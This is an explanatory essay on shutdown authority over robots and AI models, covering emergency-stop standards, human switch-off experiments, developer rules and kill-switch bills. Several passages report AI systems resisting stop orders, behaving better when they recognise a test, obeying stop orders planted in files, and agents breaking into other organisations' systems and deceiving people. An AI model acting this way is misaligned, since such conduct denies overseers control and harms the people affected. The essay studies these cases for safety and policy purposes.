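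| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Much of the resistance seems to come from doubt about whether an order is authorized. In the typed-command tasks, Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of orders when it couldn't check the signature and none when it could. But the signature check came with instructions that identified the operator and listed stopping as one of the available responses, so those instructions may explain some of the improvement.

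Models sometimes resist even when they don't doubt the order. In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, although these were fewer than 1% of all responses there. A second AI system sorted the reasons that models gave. In the typed-command tasks, models expressed suspicion that the order was false in 39% of failures and said the task came first in 22%. In one case, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because of its budget but took this as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the fault-fixing tasks, models gave no explanation in about half of the failures. Models resisted least in all three settings when the task was cancelled, as we would expect if they resist for the sake of the task, since cancelling it removes the reason to carry on.

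A model that is easy to stop can also be stopped by people with no authority to shut it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders, so anyone who could get a sentence into a file it was reading had a good chance of stopping it. Qwen ignored all the planted orders, but it also ignored nearly half of the real ones when it had no signature to check.

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and found a similar tension. In one test, a user told the model to act and accept a lower payoff, which measured how easily people could exploit it. In the other, the user told it to wait and give up a higher payoff, which measured how easily they could stop it. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited when told to without also being easy to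 exploit. Waiting is a milder demand than shutting down, but the result suggests that models that obey stop orders often obey bad orders too.

Models had fewer ways to resist in *ShutdownMod* than in Palisade's tests, so its low rates of resistance do not refute Palisade's high ones. The models could reply to a shutdown order, but the researchers blocked any commands they tried to run and gave them no chance to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that people had given the models, so the results do not show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training.

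Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. After the order to stop, the average estimate was at least 0.95 for both sets of benchmark tasks and 0.79 for the real sessions. Records of genuine use averaged 0.81, so the real sessions looked no more like a test than ordinary work does.

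Developers have replaced most of the models in the older experiments. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all have successors in the table, as do the Kimi and DeepSeek models from the Berkeley study. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Grok 4's 72% and Grok 4.6's 0.4% come from different tests, so comparing them does not establish that xAI has fixed the problem.

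### Outside the laboratory

There is less evidence from real use. Rogelberg describes a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found 698 cases, or about one in 260, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. These cases cover all kinds of misbehaviour, so fewer of them, and possibly none, involved shutdown. Anthropic said in 2025 that when people used Claude, it had not seen behaviour like that in its blackmail experiment.

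The incidents of 2026 were more serious. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff*, a German radio report from September, describes several in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers and deliberately deceived people about their aims. According to the report, the systems did this to solve tasks they had been given. It does not mention any resistance to being stopped. The researcher Hagendorff calls efforts to align AI with human aims "extremely successful", except in systems of many agents. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented agents giving up their own chance of completing a task to benefit their group. This is hard to explain as devotion to their own task, and it makes it difficult to predict how agents will behave in groups from tests of one model at a time.

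## Who can switch off a robot

The red button in Palisade Research's robot-dog experiment worked through software that the language model could access. Engineers of industrial machines try to avoid this by keeping the emergency stop separate from the program that runs the machine. A robot with a separate stop is in one way easier to switch off than an AI model in a data centre, because anyone standing next to it can press the button. But a walking robot may fall over when it loses power. Its maker may also be able to stop it from another continent.

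### How an emergency stop works

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, recognises three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial switches, and Control Design, a trade magazine that explains the same categories in the American code NFPA 79, define them in much the same way:

- Category 0: the stop cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
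- Category 1: the motors keep their power while they bring the machine to a halt, and then lose it.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to a halt and keep their power afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a category 2 stop leaves the machine's power on. The maker chooses between the two by assessing the risks. For example, a heavy saw blade may spin for many seconds after the power is cut, so it can be safer to leave the motor on long enough to brake it.

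A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops. ISO (1996) required the stop to override all other functions in all operating modes, without impairing anything designed to release a trapped person. ISO (2006) specified that a single human action must be enough to trigger it. The current edition, from 2015, keeps both rules. ISO applies it to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the 2006 edition, adds that the button should be red on a yellow background where practicable, and that designers should guard against accidental presses. Resetting the button only allows someone to restart the machine.

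Anyone in a factory who sees a danger can press the emergency stop, and has the authority to do so, without logging in or proving who they are. Biyani and colleagues' AI models, by contrast, could check a digital signature before obeying an order to stop. Letting anyone stop a machine makes sense where a false alarm means only some lost production. It would suit a surgical robot less well, since stopping halfway through an operation could hurt the patient.

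### Robots that fall when they lose power

A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a robot as tall as NEO fell without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (16 miles an hour). A robot whose joints went slack would crumple and probably land less hard, but it could still injure a toddler underneath it.

A category 1 stop lets the robot kneel or sit down before it loses power. But kneeling depends on the sensors and software that keep the robot balanced, and a fault in these may be the reason someone pressed the button. Designers could add a timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. That would give a working robot time to get down safely, but a faulty one could walk about three metres in that time and would then fall anyway.

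The better choice also depends on what the robot is doing. If it is crushing someone's hand, people will want the power off immediately, but if it is carrying a pan of boiling water past a child, they will want it to put the pan down first. A person pressing a single red button can't tell the robot which situation it is in. The button is still useful, because a robot that is swinging its arms at people is usually less dangerous once it has lost power and fallen to the floor.

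Until recently, no international safety standard dealt with this problem in workplaces. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft, which means national experts are still commenting on it.

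Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta, which makes robot components, so publication would come in about mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt it as a European standard too. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote pilot always steered.

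The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027. It requires machinery to have at least one emergency stop device, with exceptions much like those in ISO 13850. Autonomous mobile machinery must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, restart it, or move it to a safe position. Connecting a remote device to a machine must not create a hazard. If the ISO timetable holds, makers of walking robots will have to meet these requirements for about 18 months before there is a finished standard for how to do so.

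### The bystander and the owner

Nobody can unplug a robot that runs on a battery, so a bystander depends on whatever controls the maker has put on its body. Fourier's robot has an emergency stop and Rux has a reset hole, but 1X's launch announcement for NEO listed neither. A guest in a home with a NEO could try telling it to stop, but wouldn't have the app and might not know whether the robot obeys guests.

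The owner has more ways to stop the robot but cannot always rely on them. A command from her phone may have to pass through the phone network, the maker's servers and her home Wi-Fi to reach the robot. If the phone and those three links each work 99% of the time, and fail independently, her command will fail about one time in 25. That failure rate is too high for stopping a robot that is leaning on someone, though it is acceptable for starting the vacuuming.

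A button on the robot can be hard to use too. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, gave people the chance to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. Pressing its button briefly made it report its status, while holding the button down shut it off. The experimenter had explained this only minutes earlier. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, some as many as seven. Eleven people needed the experimenter's help. The participants were mostly university students in a quiet room, with nothing at stake. An emergency stop avoids this difficulty because it has only one function, which a single action triggers.

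### The maker

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested how much control a manufacturer keeps over a vehicle after selling it. Ruter was worried about the same kind of connection that carries software updates to the robot NEO. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how it took two electric buses into a chamber inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL.

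Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, and Yutong had access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not claim that Yutong had ever done so. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet, so Ruter found no risk that they would send pictures abroad.

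Yutong denied that it could control the buses remotely, saying that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This doesn't fully address Ruter's concern about the power supply, since a bus without power will stop even if its steering is protected. The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that Yutong also called a remote shutdown technically impossible, so the two companies disagree about whether it can be done.

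In September 2026, the accounting firm EY audited electric buses from seven Chinese and European suppliers for Movia, a Danish transport agency. The Straits Times reports that Yutong scored top marks for complying with United Nations cybersecurity standards and for managing software updates. Those marks are reassuring about hackers but less informative about what Yutong itself could do, because a maker can protect its update channel very well against everyone else and still be able to stop the bus through it.

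Ruter's remedy was to control the connection between the manufacturer and the bus. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate it. Ruter could also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus. It is introducing both measures, along with firewalls and stricter requirements for future purchases. It warned that this would become harder as manufacturers integrate vehicle systems more closely and add driver support and autonomy. By the same reasoning, a humanoid robot that depends on a remote model for much of what it does would be a harder case than the bus, since cutting the connection might also stop it from working.

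Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong's access was for software updates and diagnostics, which operators want. Singapore, which had 20 Yutong public buses, used a simpler safeguard. CNA's *LTA to conduct independent tests to ensure public buses cannot be controlled* reports that authorised staff install updates by cable at the depot, after the Land Transport Authority has checked and approved them. In January 2026 the authority announced independent tests to verify the manufacturers' assurances that they could not control the buses remotely. It was also preparing to move to wireless updates because they let operators fix security flaws quickly, although the same kind of connection may also let a maker stop all its machines.

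This access also affects a robot's purpose, because a maker that can replace the robot's software can change what it does and perhaps what it aims at. A firewall like Ruter's lets the owner block such changes, but she has to understand an update to know whether to block it. Few buyers of household robots could do that, so most must either trust the maker or go without repairs.

A maker can also stop its robots without meaning to. Embodied sold Moxie, a talking companion robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on the company's servers for conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and that the robots would lose their main functions once the servers shut down. Parents had to explain this to children who had grown attached to the robot. The company later offered software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement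 server.

Moxie's owners could switch the robot off with its power button, but they couldn't use the button to keep it running. Nobody had ordered the robot to stop for doing something wrong. Lee Der-Horng, a transport researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks buyers of equipment that relies on a supplier's software should ask, "if that relationship breaks down, can we keep operating?" Ruter was worried that a supplier might interfere, while Moxie's owners needed one that would stay in business. Isolating a robot from its maker protects against interference but could also cut off the support the robot needs to run.

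### Governments

A government can try to decide who can stop a machine by restricting which machines people may buy. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Norway proposed limiting purchases of public buses from countries with which it has no formal security agreement, including China. It also proposed letting operators set aside the zero-emission rule for buses when national security was at stake. The same reasoning would apply to robots that a foreign maker could stop or reprogram.

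Choosing suppliers by country is an imprecise way to deal with remote access. Ruter stressed that its findings applied to connected vehicles in general, not to one manufacturer or country, and a hacker could exploit a badly protected European bus as easily as a Chinese one. Nationality matters more if the concern is that a government will order a manufacturer to use its access, because protection against hackers would not prevent that. Movia calculated in 2025 that avoiding Chinese electric buses would also cost an extra 13 million to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

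The European Parliament annexed a model licence for designers to its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The licence instructed them to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation, but the resolution was not binding. The kill switch it described was close to an emergency stop that the robot's user could operate, and Parliament did not propose a separate switch for governments.

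Norway's proposal would prevent a foreign manufacturer from using the off switch, and the Parliament's would give users a switch within reach. Neither would help much if the person who controls the switch chose not to use it.

### Whether people use the switch

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 38 people (after exclusions) played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which made clever suggestions to some players and poor ones to others, and was either agreeable or pushy. The players knew in advance that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality.

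When the order came over a walkie-talkie, iCat begged to stay on. To switch it off, people had to turn a dial, which slowed its speech until it fell silent. All 38 did so, but some took much longer than others. The average times from the order until the dial reached "off" were:

| | Pushy robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

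Each average comes from only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care. The robot begged every time, so the experiment can't show how much difference the begging made.

Horstmann and colleagues tested whether people would switch off a robot that objected. Their 85 participants spent about ten minutes with a robot called Nao, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. Nao chatted and joked with some of them and kept to the task with others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was afraid the dark would not end. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection.

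People who switched the robot off took an average of 10 seconds when it objected and 4.7 seconds when it did not. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. People were not significantly more or less likely to leave the robot on if it had been chatty.

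Some of the 14 who left Nao on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. They were also free to leave it on, so they were not ignoring an order. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter told 106 people at the outset to switch the robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had more positive attitudes to robots or found the request uncomfortable.

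Timing may explain why a third of these people disobeyed the experimenter when none of Bartneck's participants did. Bartneck's participants heard the order immediately before the robot began to beg, while the people in the later experiment had received theirs at the start. If timing is the reason, a clear reminder might overcome most people's reluctance. But the robots and the wording of their pleas also differed, so nobody can be sure without an experiment that changes only the timing.

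None of these robots was doing any harm. Someone who sees a robot crushing a child's hand will presumably not consider the robot's feelings, and nothing in the experiments suggests otherwise. The results are more worrying for less obvious dangers, such as a household robot that starts behaving slightly oddly. Its owner may have known it for years rather than ten minutes, and may put off stopping it because it is pleasant and usually right.

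The way a robot stops may also affect how people feel about stopping it. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm leaned over and seemed to take an interest. The students then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once, and 17 of those 20 described it with terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before losing power. Only 3 of those 20 described it negatively, and most said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

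The folding arm moved much as a walking robot would in a category 1 stop, so the safer way of stopping may also be the less upsetting one. However, the students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more likeable and more intelligent than the other students did, and Bartneck and colleagues found that people took longest to switch off a robot with those qualities. A gentler shutdown could therefore make switching off a robot less distressing but make people slower to do it next time. Oberlender and Erel had each student switch off the arm only once, so we can't tell from their experiment which effect would be stronger.

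The researchers wrote the robot Nao's plea to stay on, and an experimenter in another room chose when it would speak. Nao itself had no wish to stay on. A robot can therefore be hard to switch off because of what someone has programmed it to say, even if it has no goal that shutdown would frustrate. A company that earned money for every hour its robots ran could put a similar plea in their software. The owner could still switch her robot off, but if she gave in to the plea, she would be serving the company's purpose while believing that she was being kind to the robot.

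## Who may switch off an advanced AI model

An advanced AI model has no body to put an emergency stop on, and no red button shuts it off, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many computers.

### What there is to switch off

A model in use consists of many copies of the same weights (the numbers that make up the model), loaded onto servers in different data centres. A user can stop one conversation or task. The developer can suspend a customer's account, which leaves the model running for everyone else, or stop every copy from answering anyone. People who call for a kill switch, a means of halting an AI system in an emergency, usually mean stopping every copy. Even then, the weights remain in storage, so the developer can start the model again. Programs that the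 model has already launched on other computers may also keep running.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 copies of a model running and its command to stop reaches 99.9% of them, leaving ten running. If the model only answers questions, this hardly matters, and engineers can stop the ten later. But if the model is an agent that can copy itself to other machines, even one remaining copy may be enough to undo the shutdown.

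Companies other than the developer may also be able to switch off a model. Amazon, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic, and a cloud provider could presumably cut off the servers it rents out, even if the developer objected.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can shut down every copy. The developer can close its own service, but downloaded copies will still work. A government could order hosting companies in its own country to remove the model, but it could do little about a copy on private hardware that it doesn't know about. A developer that publishes the weights therefore gives up most of its control over the switch and can't get it back.

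### What developers tell their models

A developer can shut down its servers without the model's cooperation. But an agent in the middle of a task may receive the order to stop as a message, and must then judge whether the sender has any authority.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining its principals' ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. If the principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The company says it has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it is especially wise.

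Claude may object to an order, and it may refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks. But it must not resist a shutdown by lying, committing sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, Anthropic does not want it to resist being shut down.

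These rules treat orders to act differently from orders to stop. A machine whose only goal was corrigibility would work for a thief who became its principal, whereas Claude is supposed to refuse to work for him but let him switch it off. This also limits the damage from a mistake. If Claude wrongly decides that Anthropic's engineers are thieves, it stops working, and they can still correct it. If Anthropic had told it to resist thieves, the same mistake would lead it to resist the people responsible for it. The disadvantage is that Claude can do little about real misconduct except stop helping, and a thief with the weights could try to train it not to refuse.

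The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override in use come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of businesses that build on its models, and those of users. Text that a model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority by default, so a model that stopped because of the planted orders in Biyani and colleagues' experiment would be breaking this rule. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. A model that works independently also needs agreed limits, including a time or event at which it must stop and confirm that any agents it started have stopped too.

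The Model Spec mostly covers whose instructions take priority in ordinary use, and it does not deal with stolen weights or a rogue developer the way Anthropic's constitution does. OpenAI also writes the rules that rank highest, so the ranking protects users from one another better than from OpenAI.

Under both companies' rules, a user can stop her own task but not the model's work for anyone else. Neither company makes governments principals in their own right. An official who typed a shutdown order into a chat window would count only as a user, so a government that wants to stop a model has to go through the company.

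### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, when relations between them were already bad. The Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. At the start of June, the White House chose a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

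Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Then, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*.

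Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

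Whether the order was lawful depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
- Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, arguably count as technology too. That would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those outputs.
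- Access to the running model is what the order covered, as Anthropic describes it. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these, and that other public models, including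 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order.

The government lifted the ban after several weeks. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend against them.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal authority at least plausible, but he criticises the letter as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off as national-security assets, Congress should set standards and a process. Export law has many rules, but none defines how dangerous a model must be before officials can withdraw it, so the headline of Small Wars Journal's summary of his article, *America's AI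 Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is slightly overstated.

His criticism holds whichever side was right about the weakness in Fable. If Sacks was right, the government needed to stop a dangerous model quickly and had to use trade law to do it. If Anthropic was right, the company lost its two best products for weeks over a minor fault. In either case, no one independent examined the evidence first. Commerce claimed authority only over access by foreigners, but every American customer also lost the models, which the order's terms did not require.

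### The AI Kill Switch Act

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, which suggests that the bills in Congress have public support.

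Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed bill on shutdown, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Act would apply to systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million. It would cover any company that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

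The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. He or she would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of the following would count as an incident if it happened outside structured testing:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
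2. Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second ground sets a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the fourth would let the government intervene if a commercial model learned the wrong goal as harmlessly as the CoinRun agent did. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a national service over something trivial. But the fourth ground also makes shutdown authority depend on the machine's purpose, because under it the government can intervene only when the system's goal departs from the one its makers intended.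 If a company deliberately built a system with a harmful goal, that ground would not clearly apply.

Because the Act excludes testing, it might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face, which its sponsors cite in its favour. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could answer that red-teaming, as the Act defines it, takes place "in a controlled environment", and that an agent inside another company's computers has left that environment. That seems reasonable, but the Act also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. An unreleased model has no revenue to count towards the $500 million either.

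Companies that only publish weights may also fall outside the Act. It covers those that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and a file that people download and run themselves is not clearly any of these. If so, the makers of the models that are hardest to stop could have no duty to be able to stop them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. It would have to preserve the model's weights so that a shutdown would not destroy the model. The department would then check that the company had complied, and the Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress.

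That is much more review than Anthropic had in June. The Act would not have authorised the June order, because a weakness that a tester demonstrates is not an incident that has occurred. However, the Act would not stop the government from using export controls again.

Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would take in more than that each day. The Attorney General could also ask a court for a different kind of order, which the largest companies would probably fear more than the fine.

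### Other proposals

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, would leave the decision to switch off an advanced AI model with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling such a model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would make the developer responsible for using it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a step that needed every senator's consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study would only cause delay.

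A third bill, the Frontier Act, deals with development as well as use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new official would license independent organisations to assess the companies. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, the Frontier Act would let the government act before anything had gone wrong, which makes it more useful against a catastrophe but leaves more to officials' judgement.

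| | Who decides on a shutdown | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Department | National security |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's judgement |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu had said on 9 November that Congress could pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the bill lapses in January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new House would be more favorable to it, since Democrats won both chambers in November and chose Lieu for their fourth-ranking House post. But President Trump could veto the bill, because he dislikes anything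 that might hold back the industry, as Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

California came closer to a law of this kind in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models fully and promptly. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls it the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that a government could use, although the bill would have left the switch with developers.

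The European Union's AI Act gives the most direct power to stop a system to the person overseeing it. Article 14 will require makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let that person interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. The organisation using the system must choose someone competent and give them the authority to do this. The overseer can halt only that system, and the underlying model will go on serving other customers. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the market, and can fine a provider that refuses.

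### The case for each holder

Developers have the best claim on practical grounds. They run the servers and can see what their models are doing. Anthropic needed only hours to withdraw two models worldwide. Developers would also have to carry out anyone else's order, so leaving the decision with them removes a step. But they lose money whenever a model is off, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, argues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. If Sacks's account of June is accurate, Anthropic kept a product on sale after the government had warned that it was dangerous.

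A government can act when a company won't, and voters can remove a government. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a strong argument for requiring companies to have a switch, but a weaker one for letting officials order its use. Officials may know less about the model than its developer does, and they may dislike the developer. A company reading Hegseth's remarks would have reason to suspect that officials issued the June order to punish Anthropic, though the remarks do not prove it.

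Independent assessors would have neither the developer's financial interest nor the government's political one. Amodei argued before the June order that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under his proposal, the assessors would report on the risks and the government would decide whether to block the model. This division seems right for deciding whether to release a model, because the release can wait for a report, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was already breaking into hospitals. The assessors' independence would also depend on who chose and paid them.

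Splitting the power between holders involves a trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and the government would each order a shutdown in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, and that they judge independently:

| | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Either can order a shutdown | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

One way to soften this trade-off would be to let either the developer or the government pause a model for a few days, but require both of them, or a court, to approve any extension. Most emergencies would then get a quick response, and a false alarm would keep the model off for only a few days. In June, the government would have had to persuade Anthropic or a judge within a week to extend the pause.

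### The objections to having a switch at all

Some critics think a mandatory switch would create the danger it was supposed to prevent. A security expert quoted by Computer Weekly said that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake a shutdown order or hold it for ransom. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the Act to a 1990s government plan for an encryption chip that officials could unlock.

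The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Clipper Chip depended on keys that government agencies would have held, while under the Act the department would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out. Companies that host their models can already withdraw them, so attackers can already target that ability. The expert's point about faked orders is stronger. Staff who expect a government order, and who face a fine of $20 million a day for ignoring one, may quickly obey a convincing forgery. They would need a way to check where an order came from, much as the models in Biyani and colleagues' experiment did.

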